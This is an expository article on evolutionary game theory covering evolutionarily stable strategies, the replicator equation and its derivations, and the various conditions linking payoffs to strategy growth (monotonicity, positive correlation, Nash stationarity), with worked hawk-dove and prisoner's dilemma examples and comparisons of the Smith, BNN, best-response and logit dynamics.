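# Evolutionary stability and the assumption that higher-payoff strategies grow

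## Evolutionary stability, population games and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory is the study of large populations whose members interact repeatedly, with each member's payoff depending on what the others do. Its central question is which mixtures of behaviour last.

The theory grew out of Maynard Smith and Price's (1973) attempt, in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to kill. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce this restraint, so they looked for a benefit to the individual animal. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*,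 recounts how economists later applied the theory to people, who change their behaviour by choice.

Both versions usually assume that strategies that earn more become more common. This assumption has several forms, some stronger than others. Some ordinary ways of making decisions violate it, and familiar conclusions change when it fails.

### Populations, payoffs and equilibrium

A population game describes a very large population in which each member plays one of n strategies. The population state x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the share of members playing each strategy, and the shares add up to one. Strategy i earns a payoff Fᵢ(x) that depends on the state, and these payoff functions define the game.

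In the simplest population games, members are randomly paired to play a two-player game. Strategy i earns Aᵢⱼ against strategy j, so its average payoff is Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ. Other population games don't involve pairing. In an example from Sandholm (2015), *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, commuters choose routes to work, and the payoff to a route is minus its delay, which rises steeply once the road fills up.

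The hawk-dove game is the standard small example. Two animals contest a prize worth 2. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured, and an injury has a payoff of −4. A dove displays and backs off if its opponent escalates. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so they average (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves split the prize and get 1 each.

| Payoff to the row strategy | against Hawk | against Dove |
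|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If h is the share of hawks in the population, hawks earn 2 − 3h on average, doves earn 1 − h, and the population average is 1 − 2h².

A state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use there earns at least as much as every other strategy, so that nobody could gain by switching. A population of hawks fails this test, because each hawk earns −1 and a lone dove would earn 0. A population of doves fails too: each dove earns 1 and a lone hawk would earn 2. The two payoffs are equal only at h = 1/2, where both strategies earn 1/2, and that is the game's one equilibrium. (Two named players could also settle into one being the hawk and the other the dove. Animals that meet at random within a single population have no such labels to go by.)

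A strict equilibrium is a state in which everyone plays one strategy and any other strategy would earn strictly less. The hawk-dove game has none, but the prisoner's dilemma has one, in which everyone defects. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Everyone in a population of defectors then earns 1, and a lone cooperator would earn 0.

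### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price first put their idea roughly. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one such that, once most of the population has adopted it, no mutant strategy brings higher reproductive fitness. Their exact version has two clauses. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to an animal playing I against an opponent playing J. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy J,

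E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), and

whenever E(I, I) = E(J, I), also E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first clause is the Nash equilibrium condition, meaning that nothing does better against I than I itself. The second covers mutants that do exactly as well as the incumbents. Such mutants face no selection against them, so their numbers can drift upwards until they start meeting one another, and the results of those meetings then matter.

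The tie clause matters in the 1973 paper's own example. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles; the two-strategy game above is a later simplification. Their version of Hawk was not stable. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which retreats as soon as a fight turns dangerous, averaged 19.5. "Retaliator", which fights by the conventions until attacked and then hits back, averaged 29.0 against its own kind. No other style did better against it, so they counted it as evolutionarily stable. But Mouse also averaged 29.0 against Retaliator, and every pairing of those two styles earns the same, since neither ever starts the dangerous fighting. The tie clause requires a strict inequality, so Retaliator does not strictly meet the definition. Maynard Smith and Price recognised that this matters in practice, because if mice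 make up more than about 7 per cent of the population, a style that probes for opponents who won't hit back replaces Retaliator as the main type.

In this definition a strategy may be a mixture, and the picture is of a population whose members all randomise in the same way. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, carried the idea over to population states, where half the animals might be hawks all their lives and the other half doves. A state x is an evolutionarily stable state, or ESS, if at every other state y close enough to x,

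Σᵢ xᵢFᵢ(y) > Σᵢ yᵢFᵢ(y).

The right-hand side is the average payoff in a population at y. The left-hand side is the average payoff to a small group that joins that population with its members spread over the strategies in the proportions x. Sandholm compares this version with two others and notes that all three pick out the same states. One applies the pair of clauses from 1973 to states. The other requires a barrier against invasion, meaning some fixed size below which an invading group, whatever its make-up, earns less than the incumbents.

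Checking the condition on hawk-dove takes a few lines. The candidate is x = (1/2, 1/2), and the current state y has a share h of hawks. A half-and-half group would average

½(2 − 3h) + ½(1 − h) = 1.5 − 2h,

while the population averages 1 − 2h². The difference is 2h² − 2h + 0.5, which equals 2(h − 1/2)². That is positive at every h other than 1/2, so the even split is an ESS. At h = 0.6, for instance, hawks earn 0.2 and doves 0.4. The half-and-half group averages 0.30 and the population 0.28.

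Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, because small changes in the state cannot overturn a strict payoff advantage. An ESS need not be a strict equilibrium, as hawk-dove has just shown. Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium is equal shares. A group spread equally over the three strategies averages zero at every state, and the population does too, so the strict inequality required for an ESS never holds.

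### From payoffs to motion

These conditions all compare what different groups would earn at a given state, but they don't specify how the population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker gave this as one reason people would keep using the ESS, since it is easy to check and needs no assumption about how fitness translates into growth. However, the definition alone doesn't show that a population moved away from an ESS will return to it, which is the conclusion people usually want to draw.

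A revision protocol specifies how members of a population change strategies. It assigns a rate ρᵢⱼ at which an agent playing strategy i switches to strategy j, and this rate can depend on current payoffs and the population state. Sandholm describes agents who each carry an alarm clock that rings at random times. An agent keeps its strategy until the clock rings, then reconsiders it based only on the present situation, without forecasting what others will do.

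Now count the switches. Over a short time dt, a population of N agents contains Nxᵢ who play i, and about Nxᵢρᵢⱼdt of them move to j. Adding up the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting the departures and dividing by N dt gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the inflow to strategy i and the second term is the outflow from it. This differential equation is the dynamic that the protocol produces in the game. A real population changes at random, but the randomness averages out as N grows, so over any fixed stretch of time a large enough population very probably stays close to the equation's path. This does not hold over infinite time, because a finite population will eventually visit every possible state if every switch always has some chance of happening.

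Protocols differ in how much an agent has to know. An agent that copies a more successful neighbour needs to know only its own payoff and the neighbour's, while one that switches to the best strategy needs to know the payoff of every available strategy.

### The replicator equation

The best-known dynamic is the one Taylor and Jonker wrote down, which later authors named the replicator equation:

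dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)),

where F̄(x) = Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ(x) is the population's average payoff. Dividing both sides by xᵢ gives the strategy's growth rate per head, which is simply its payoff minus the average. A strategy that nobody plays has xᵢ = 0 and so never appears. This gives the equation rest points that are not equilibria. A population made up entirely of hawks stays that way, although a single dove would do better, because there is no dove to start from.

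Taylor and Jonker obtained the equation from reproduction. Suppose nᵢ animals play strategy i, each plays it for life, and their offspring play it too. If payoffs measure the rate of producing additional individuals, then nᵢ grows at the rate nᵢFᵢ, and the total N grows at the rate NF̄. The share xᵢ is nᵢ/N, and the quotient rule gives

dxᵢ/dt = nᵢFᵢ/N − (nᵢ/N)F̄ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

The same equation comes out of a story with no births or deaths in it. Let each agent, when the clock rings, look at one randomly chosen member of the population. If that member is earning more, the agent copies the member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. If not, the agent stays put. The protocol is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊, where [a]₊ means a when a is positive and zero otherwise. Substituting it into the inflow-outflow equation gives

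dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊).

For any pair of strategies, one of the two brackets is zero, and their difference is Fᵢ − Fⱼ. So the sum is Σⱼ xⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), which equals Fᵢ − F̄, and this gives the replicator equation again. Sandholm credits this protocol, pairwise proportional imitation, to Helbing and Schlag, who introduced it in the 1990s.

In the hawk-dove game at h = 0.6, hawks earn 0.2, doves earn 0.4 and the average payoff is 0.28. Under the replicator equation, the hawk share changes at the rate 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.28) = −0.048, so after a time of 0.1 it has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.595.

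Both derivations agree with this. In a herd of 600 hawks and 400 doves, the hawks add 600 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 12 animals in that time and the doves add 16. Hawks are then 612 of 1,028 animals, again a share of about 0.595, so their share has fallen even though their number has risen. Under imitation, a hawk whose clock rings sees a dove with probability 0.4 and finds a payoff gap of 0.2, so hawks convert at the rate 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Since hawks are 0.6 of the population, their share falls at the rate 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048.

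### Two meanings of stable

Given a dynamic, "the population comes back" has two exact meanings. A state is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance, however small, every population that starts close enough to the state always stays within that distance of it. A state is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and populations that start close enough also converge to it.

In rock-paper-scissors, equal shares are Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts near equal shares circles them forever, without moving away or converging. In hawk-dove, the replicator equation reduces to dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h), where h is the share of hawks. This is positive when h is below one half and negative when it is above, so the even split is asymptotically stable, and any population that starts with both hawks and doves converges to it.

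The ESS condition and the motion agree partly because the game has only two strategies. The hawk share can only rise or fall, so if the strategy with the higher payoff grows, knowing which strategy that is determines the direction. With three strategies, the population can move in many directions. An ESS is still asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, but a state can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS.

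Taylor and Jonker worked through such a case, a game with an equilibrium at shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. The equilibrium fails the ESS test because a small group made up of 18 parts strategy 1 to 17 parts strategy 2 can enter and get a higher average payoff than the incumbents. The replicator equation nevertheless returns the population to the equilibrium, because a strategy's growth depends on its own players' payoffs, while the ESS condition compares group averages. Within the invading group, players of strategy 2 get much higher payoffs than players of strategy 1. Strategy 2 therefore grows, the group's ratio shifts, and the population changes direction and spirals back to the equilibrium. To exploit its advantage, the group would have to hold the ratio at 18 to 17 by transferring fitness from its higher-payoff members to its lower-payoff ones, and nothing in an ordinary population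 does that.

### The premise that links payoffs to growth

So any claim that a population returns to an ESS needs an extra premise, roughly that strategies with higher current payoffs grow relative to those with lower payoffs.

Without the premise, the conclusion can fail. Suppose agents copied only those earning less than themselves, with probability proportional to the gap. Every sign in the replicator equation would flip. At h = 0.6 the hawk share would rise at the rate 0.048, and the population would move towards all hawks. The payoffs would be unchanged, so the even split would still be an ESS. This copying rule is implausible as an account of behaviour, but the definition of an ESS does not exclude it.

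The exact wording of the premise that higher-payoff strategies grow matters, because a population can satisfy it informally and still not return to an ESS. Taylor and Jonker also described a three-strategy game in which equal shares are an ESS and the replicator equation leads back to them. If the same population breeds in separate generations instead of continuously, each generation's change overshoots a little, and the population can spiral outwards even though higher payoffs still mean faster growth.

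The premise that higher-payoff strategies grow looks obvious when payoffs are numbers of offspring, because it is then close to a definition. Taylor and Jonker chose units in which an animal's payoff is the number of additional individuals it produces per unit of time. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, payoffs are also numbers of offspring, offspring inherit the parent's rule for choosing a strategy, and successful rules spread. One can still doubt the inheritance, since Taylor and Jonker assumed haploid animals whose young play exactly as the parent did. But given that kind of inheritance, a strategy with a higher payoff necessarily grows faster.

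When the players are people, payoffs represent how much they like the outcomes, and a payoff changes the population only if someone notices it and acts on it. People can make mistakes in doing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which a strategy's high payoff may depend more on the current make-up of the population than on its own merits, so the advantage could disappear once much of the population has switched to it.

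A simpler difficulty is that Fᵢ(x) is an average over all possible opponents, and no agent meets them all. In the population with 60 per cent hawks, the average payoff is 0.2 for hawks and 0.4 for doves, but a single contest gives −4 to an injured hawk and otherwise 0, 1 or 2. A hawk gets 2, the highest payoff in the game, whenever it meets a dove and in half of its fights with other hawks, or in seven of every ten contests. A dove that sees one of these wins and judges by it alone will switch to hawk, the strategy with the lower average payoff. Whether the population still moves towards the strategy with the higher average payoff depends on how often such errors happen and how agents respond to the payoffs they see.

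## Exact versions of the assumption

Game theorists have used several versions of the assumption that higher-payoff strategies grow. Growth can mean the share of the population that a strategy gains, or that gain relative to the number already playing it. The assumption can apply to every pair of strategies, to each strategy compared with the average, or only to the population's overall direction of change.

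Vᵢ = dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which strategy i's share xᵢ changes, and Gᵢ = Vᵢ/xᵢ is its growth rate per head. If one strategy goes from 1% of the population to 2% while another goes from 50% to 51%, both shares rise by one percentage point, but the first has doubled while the second has grown by only 2%. The shares always add up to one, so the Vᵢ add up to zero.

### Ranking strategies by growth per head

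A dynamic is monotone if, at every state and for every pair of strategies i and j in use,

Gᵢ(x) > Gⱼ(x) if and only if Fᵢ(x) > Fⱼ(x).

The ratio xᵢ/xⱼ grows at the rate Gᵢ − Gⱼ, so under a monotone dynamic a strategy always gains on any other strategy with a lower payoff. The replicator equation is monotone because its growth gap Gᵢ − Gⱼ equals the payoff gap Fᵢ − Fⱼ. In other monotone dynamics, the growth gap can be any size, as long as it has the same sign as the payoff gap.

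Nachbar introduced the condition in 1990 as "relative monotonicity", and it still has no standard name. Friedman called it "order-compatibility" in 1991, as Viossat (2009) notes in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, called it "monotonicity", and Hofbauer and Weibull later wrote "payoff monotonicity". These authors mostly had in mind dynamics in which unused strategies never appear, and that restriction matters a good deal.

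*Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull 1995) adds a condition that compares each strategy's payoff with the population average. A dynamic is payoff positive if the growth rate of every strategy in use is positive when the strategy earns more than the average, negative when it earns less, and zero when it earns exactly the average. Nachbar called this "sign-preserving". The replicator equation meets this condition too, but in general neither condition implies the other.

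An example from a family of dynamics in Viossat (2011), *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, shows why. Let payoffs be amounts of food, let f(Fᵢ) be the fitness that an amount Fᵢ produces, and let the dynamic be

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(f(Fᵢ) − f̄), where f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼf(Fⱼ).

This is monotone whenever f is increasing, but it need not be payoff positive. Suppose fitness is the square of food, and three equally common strategies earn 3, 2 and 0 units of food. The average payoff is 1.67, so the middle strategy is above average. But the fitnesses are 9, 4 and 0, with an average of 4.33, so the middle strategy shrinks at a per-capita rate of 0.33. A dynamic can also be payoff positive without being monotone. If the same three strategies had growth rates of 1, 2 and −3, the signs would be right, but the second-best strategy would grow faster than the best.

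Weibull's weak payoff positivity requires only that, whenever some strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. (An unused strategy counts, with the growth rate it would have if a few people took it up.) Payoff positivity implies this directly. Monotone growth also implies it, because growth rates, weighted by shares, average to zero. If the strategies in use earn different payoffs, the best of them has the highest growth rate, which must be positive. If they all earn the same, they all have zero growth, and any unused strategy that would earn more must have a positive growth rate.

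### Mixtures

Monotone growth compares only pure strategies. Samuelson and Zhang extended the comparison to mixtures. A mixture p, which puts weight pᵢ on strategy i, has payoff Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ and growth rate Σᵢ pᵢGᵢ, which is the growth rate of the weighted geometric mean of the shares. A dynamic is aggregate monotone if, of any two mixtures, the one with the higher payoff has the higher growth rate.

This sounds like a modest extension, but it leaves almost nothing except the replicator equation. Take payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 again. A mixture of two-thirds strategy 1 and one-third strategy 3 earns exactly 2, the same as strategy 2. With slightly more of strategy 1 the mixture must outgrow strategy 2, and with slightly less it must lag behind. So at exactly two-thirds the growth rates must be equal: G₂ = ⅔G₁ + ⅓G₃. The same argument works for any three payoffs, so a plot of growth rates against payoffs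 must be a rising straight line, Gᵢ = λFᵢ + c. Growth rates weighted by shares average to zero, which forces c = −λF̄ and gives

dxᵢ/dt = λ(x) xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

That is the replicator equation with a speed λ that can vary with the state. In a single population, changing the speed does not alter the path. Viossat points out that when several populations interact, each can have its own speed, so the paths can differ.

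Two conditions fall between monotonicity and aggregate monotonicity in strength. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) defined convex monotone dynamics, in which a mixture that earns more than a pure strategy always outgrows that strategy. Viossat added concave monotone dynamics, in which a pure strategy that earns more than a mixture always outgrows the mixture. Aggregate monotonicity implies both conditions, and each of them implies monotonicity because a pure strategy is a special case of a mixture.

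The names refer to the shape of f in the food example. If f is increasing, the dynamic is convex monotone exactly when f is convex, concave monotone exactly when f is concave, and aggregate monotone exactly when f is a straight line. Squaring is convex, and it fails the concave condition because strategy 2 earns 2 and an even mixture of the other two earns only 1.5, yet the mixture's average fitness is 4.5 against 4. The square root is concave, and it fails the convex condition. With payoffs of 36, 16 and 1, an even mixture of the outer two earns 18.5, more than the middle strategy, but its average fitness is 3.5 against 4. Whether a dynamic is convex or concave monotone determines whether it eliminates certain dominated strategies.

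Separate generations have the same effect as a concave f. The discrete-time replicator equation multiplies a strategy's share each generation by (C + Fᵢ)/(C + F̄), where C is a background fitness that everyone has. The logarithm of the share therefore changes by ln(C + Fᵢ), which is concave in Fᵢ, minus a term common to all strategies. Viossat uses this to show that a dynamic that is aggregate monotone in continuous time is only concave monotone in discrete time.

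### Positive correlation

A much weaker condition looks at the population as a whole. A dynamic satisfies positive correlation if, at every state where it is not at rest,

Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ > 0.

Since the Vᵢ add up to zero, this sum is n times the covariance between the strategies' rates of change and their payoffs, counting each strategy once however many people play it. Geometrically, the direction of motion must make an acute angle with the payoff vector. Sandholm describes this as about the weakest useful condition, because it rules out only half of the possible directions.

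There is also a reading in terms of individual switches. Substituting the inflow-outflow equation for Vᵢ and collecting terms gives

Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢρᵢⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ).

Here xᵢρᵢⱼ is the flow of people from strategy i to strategy j, and Fⱼ − Fᵢ is what each of them gains at current payoffs. So positive correlation requires that, whenever the population moves, the people who switch gain on balance, though some can lose. People who judge strategies from a few trials sometimes switch to worse ones by mistake, and enough of these switches make the sum negative.

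The gain is measured at current payoffs, which change as people switch. For this reason, *Finite composite games* (2015) links positive correlation to what Swinkels called "myopic adjustment". In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, so anyone who switches to defection gains 1. But the average payoff is 1 + c when a share c of the population cooperates, so it falls from 2 to 1 as cooperation disappears.

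Monotone growth implies positive correlation in any dynamic where unused strategies never appear. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, proves this by splitting the strategies into those with rising shares and those with falling shares. Every rising strategy has a higher growth rate per head than every falling one, so by monotonicity it earns more. The total share gained equals the total share lost, so the sum of the strategies' payoffs, each multiplied by the rate of change of its share, is positive.

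Payoff positivity implies it by an even shorter argument. Because the Vᵢ add up to zero, replacing Fᵢ with Fᵢ − F̄ doesn't change the sum ΣVᵢFᵢ. After the replacement no term is negative, because strategies with above-average payoffs are growing and those with below-average payoffs are shrinking.

Positive correlation does not imply any of the growth-rate conditions. A population that never moves satisfies positive correlation, because the condition applies only when there is movement, but it satisfies none of the growth-rate conditions. Weak payoff positivity does not imply positive correlation. Suppose three equally common strategies earn 10, 6 and 0, and their shares change at rates in the proportion −3, +1 and +2. An above-average strategy is growing, as weak positivity requires, but multiplying each payoff by its rate of change and adding the results gives −30 + 6 + 0 = −24, and positive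 correlation requires a positive sum.

Even when the population does move, positive correlation can be a very weak condition. If the payoffs are 2, 1.9 and 0, and the shares change in the proportion −1, +1.06 and −0.06, the sum of payoff times change is −2 + 2.014 = 0.014. This is positive, although almost all the movement is away from the best strategy. The correlation coefficient is about 0.006. To exclude such cases, Sandholm (2012), in *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, defined strong positive correlation on a region of states. It requires the correlation to be at least some fixed c > 0 at every state in the region where the population moves. The correlation is also the cosine of the angle between the direction of motion and the payoffs (after subtracting their simple average), so the angle must stay at least a fixed amount below 90 degrees. This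 makes strict equilibria stable, even though the equilibrium strategy's share may still fall at times.

### Nash stationarity

None of these conditions guarantees that the population stops in the right places. Nash stationarity does:

V(x) = 0 if and only if x is a Nash equilibrium.

Positive correlation implies half of this condition, that the population rests at every Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium every strategy in use earns the maximum payoff m. Any strategy that earns less is unused, so its share cannot fall. Since the Vᵢ sum to zero, Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ = Σᵢ Vᵢ(Fᵢ − m), which therefore cannot be positive, and by positive correlation the population must be at rest. The other half, that the population rests nowhere else, needs a separate argument. It does not hold under imitation, since an all-hawk population is at rest under the replicator equation even when it is not a Nash equilibrium.

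Rest here concerns the shares only. Individuals can go on switching as long as the flows cancel.

*Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2018) uses "payoff monotonic" in a different sense, for a dynamic that satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity. This definition excludes the replicator equation, the standard example of a monotone dynamic, and includes the Smith dynamic, which violates monotone growth.

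### Two strategies

Most of these distinctions vanish when a game has two strategies and both are in use. Then V₂ = −V₁, and each condition reduces to the sign of V₁:

- Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ = V₁(F₁ − F₂), so positive correlation requires strategy 1's share to rise if it moves at all while strategy 1 earns more.
- G₁ − G₂ = V₁/(x₁x₂), so monotone growth requires V₁ to have the same sign as F₁ − F₂.
- F₁ − F̄ = x₂(F₁ − F₂), so being better than average is the same as being better than the other strategy, and payoff positivity coincides with monotone growth.

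With two strategies, even strong positive correlation adds no further requirement, because the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The only remaining difference from monotone growth is that positive correlation lets the population stay still when payoffs differ. Adding Nash stationarity removes that difference.

So two-strategy games like hawk-dove are a poor test of the assumption. With three strategies, the conditions are no longer equivalent, and some ordinary ways of choosing a strategy meet conditions that others fail.

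### Five families compared at one state

Suppose three strategies currently earn 2, 1.9 and 0, and their shares are 50%, 1% and 49%. The table gives each strategy's growth rate per head under the best-known member of each family. Units of time differ between rows, so growth rates can be compared only within a row. The last two columns follow Sandholm's classification.

| Dynamic | Earns 2, share 50% | Earns 1.9, share 1% | Earns 0, share 49% | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity |
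|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.98 | 0.88 | −1.02 | Yes | No |
| Smith | 1.96 | 93.0 | −3.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | 0.10 | 86.2 | −1.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Best response | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Logit (noise level 1) | −0.02 | 43.4 | −0.86 | For adjusted payoffs | Approximately |

Only the replicator row ranks all three growth rates in the order of the payoffs.

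**Imitative dynamics.** An agent looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and decides whether to copy. The protocol is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼrᵢⱼ, where xⱼ is the chance of meeting someone who plays j and rᵢⱼ is the rate of copying after such a meeting. The dynamic is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(rⱼᵢ − rᵢⱼ).

Sandholm's definition also requires that, for any third strategy k, the net rate of copying from k to j is at least the net rate from k to i exactly when j earns at least as much as i. The growth rate Gᵢ is the average of these net rates over the population, so growth rates have the same order as payoffs. Imitative dynamics are therefore monotone, which implies positive correlation. Imitative dynamics fail Nash stationarity because they rest wherever all the strategies in use earn the same, even if an unused strategy would earn more.

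The way agents copy one another determines the shape of f. Suppose agents reconsider at a rate a(Fᵢ) that falls as their own payoff rises, and then copy the first person they meet, whatever that person's payoff. The growth rate is the population average of a minus a(Fᵢ), so f is −a. If mainly the worst-off reconsider, a falls steeply at low payoffs and then flattens out, which makes f concave. Suppose instead that agents copy whoever they meet at a rate c(Fⱼ) that rises with that person's payoff. Then f is c, and it is convex if agents mainly copy people with very high payoffs. When a or c is linear, both rules give the replicator equation.

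Copying more than one person can break monotone growth. In *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022), a learner may take different traits from different role models, so a combination of traits can spread without anyone copying it whole. Monotone growth then fails for the combinations but holds for the separate traits.

**Pairwise comparison.** Here the agent picks a strategy at random from a list of all strategies and switches to it at a positive rate only if it earns more than the agent's current one. In the simplest version the rate is the payoff difference, ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. This gives the Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith introduced in 1984 to model drivers choosing routes:

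dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊.

The protocol differs from the one behind the replicator equation only in lacking the factor xⱼ. An agent draws candidate strategies from a list that includes each strategy once, rather than from the population, where common strategies appear more often.

Positive correlation holds because nobody switches to a strategy with a lower payoff, so every term in the sum over switches is zero or positive. For Nash stationarity, suppose some people play a strategy that earns less than the best one. They move to the best strategy at a positive rate and nobody leaves it, so its share rises. The population can therefore be at rest only if everyone earns the highest payoff.

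Monotone growth fails, and the state in the table shows by how much. Strategy 1 takes in 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 from strategy 3 and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 from strategy 2, and loses nobody. Strategy 2 takes in 0.49 × 1.9 = 0.931 from strategy 3 and loses 0.001 to strategy 1. Strategy 3 only loses. So

V₁ = 0.981, V₂ = 0.930, V₃ = −1.911.

Dividing each strategy's growth by its share gives a per-head growth rate of 1.96 for strategy 1 and 93 for strategy 2. Strategy 2, the second-best, therefore grows about 47 times as fast per head as strategy 1, the best. After a time of 0.01, strategy 1's share has risen from 50% to about 51% and strategy 2's from 1% to about 1.9%.

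Positive correlation holds almost perfectly: the sum is 0.981 × 2 + 0.930 × 1.9 = 3.729, and the correlation coefficient is above 0.999. The people leaving strategy 3 find strategies 1 and 2 equally easily and like them almost equally well, so they divide almost evenly between them. If they had copied others, they would have met players of strategy 1 fifty times as often as players of strategy 2.

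Payoff positivity can also fail. If strategy 2 earned 0.9 instead of 1.9, it would earn less than the population average of 1.009. Its share would still grow, at a rate of 0.43, because the 49% who earn nothing would still gain by switching to it.

The same thing happens under any dynamic that changes smoothly with the state and lets people take up an unused strategy that is not the best. That strategy's share rises at some positive rate from nearly zero, so its growth rate per head is at first very large, higher than that of a best strategy that half the population already plays. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, accordingly separate whether a dynamic is innovative, meaning that unused strategies can appear, from whether it is payoff-monotone.

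A little innovation restores Nash stationarity. Suppose agents mostly imitate but occasionally compare their strategy with one from the full list. The dynamic is then a weighted sum of an imitative part and a pairwise comparison part. At any state that is not an equilibrium, the pairwise part contributes a positive amount to Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ and the imitative part contributes zero or more, so the total is positive and the population cannot be at rest. In the population of hawks, for example, someone eventually tries dove. However, the combined dynamic no longer satisfies monotone growth, at least near states where some strategies are rare.

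**Brown-von Neumann-Nash.** Under this protocol agents compare a candidate strategy with the population average and not with what they are earning themselves: ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − F̄]₊. Writing F̂ᵢ for the excess payoff Fᵢ − F̄, the dynamic is

dxᵢ/dt = [F̂ᵢ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [F̂ⱼ]₊.

Brown and von Neumann proposed it in 1950 for zero-sum games, and Nash used a discrete-time version the next year to prove that equilibria exist. Multiplying each Vᵢ by F̂ᵢ and adding up, the second term disappears because excess payoffs weighted by shares average to zero. What is left is

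Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ = Σᵢ ([F̂ᵢ]₊)²,

which is positive whenever some strategy earns more than the average. A state where no strategy does is exactly a Nash equilibrium, and there every switching rate is zero. So both positive correlation and Nash stationarity come out of one line of algebra.

Since agents ignore their own payoffs, some switch to strategies with lower payoffs, and the best strategy can shrink. If the shares in the example are 60%, 1% and 39%, the average payoff is 1.219, strategies 1 and 2 are both above it, and V₁ = 0.781 − 0.6 × 1.462 = −0.096. Strategy 1 shrinks because some agents leave it for strategy 2, which has the second-highest payoff but is also above average. Sandholm objects that agents would need to know the average payoff in the whole population, which they could hardly find out unless someone published it.

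**Best response.** Agents who reconsider switch to a strategy that is currently best. If B(x) is the best reply to the state x, the dynamic is

dx/dt = B(x) − x.

Everyone who reconsiders ends up with the maximum payoff, so Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ equals the maximum payoff minus the average, which is positive except at a Nash equilibrium. The best strategy grows and all the others shrink, so growth rates per head are never in the wrong order. But the others all shrink at the same rate of 1 per head, whether they earn 1.9 or 0, so they don't have the strict ranking that monotone growth requires.

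When several strategies tie for best, B(x) can be any mixture of them, so the equation no longer determines a single path. For example, at the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, the population may stay there, leave at once, or leave after a delay. Sandholm therefore states positive correlation and Nash stationarity for this dynamic in versions that allow several possible motions from one state.

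**Logit.** Agents usually choose good strategies but sometimes choose worse ones. When one reconsiders, it picks strategy i with probability

Lᵢ(x) = exp(Fᵢ(x)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ(x)/η),

whatever it was playing before, and the dynamic is dxᵢ/dt = Lᵢ(x) − xᵢ. The noise level η sets how often agents choose worse strategies. Near zero they almost always pick the best one, and when η is large they choose almost at random.

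Logit fails positive correlation even with two strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose everyone defects and η = 1. Agents who reconsider choose cooperation with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, although it earns 1 less. The share of cooperators therefore rises from zero, and the sum is −0.27. The population comes to rest with 27% cooperating, which is not a Nash equilibrium. With η = 0.2, it comes to rest with 0.7% cooperating, which is close to a Nash equilibrium.

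What logit does satisfy is positive correlation with the payoffs adjusted to

F̃ᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x) − η ln xᵢ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference. Sandholm calls these virtual payoffs. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so the adjustment gives rare strategies a bonus. The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the formula for Lᵢ shows that Fᵢ equals η ln Lᵢ plus a term common to all strategies, and common terms drop out because the Vᵢ add up to zero. Hence

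Σᵢ VᵢF̃ᵢ = η Σᵢ (Lᵢ − xᵢ)(ln Lᵢ − ln xᵢ).

The two brackets always have the same sign, so the sum is positive unless L = x, when the population is at rest.

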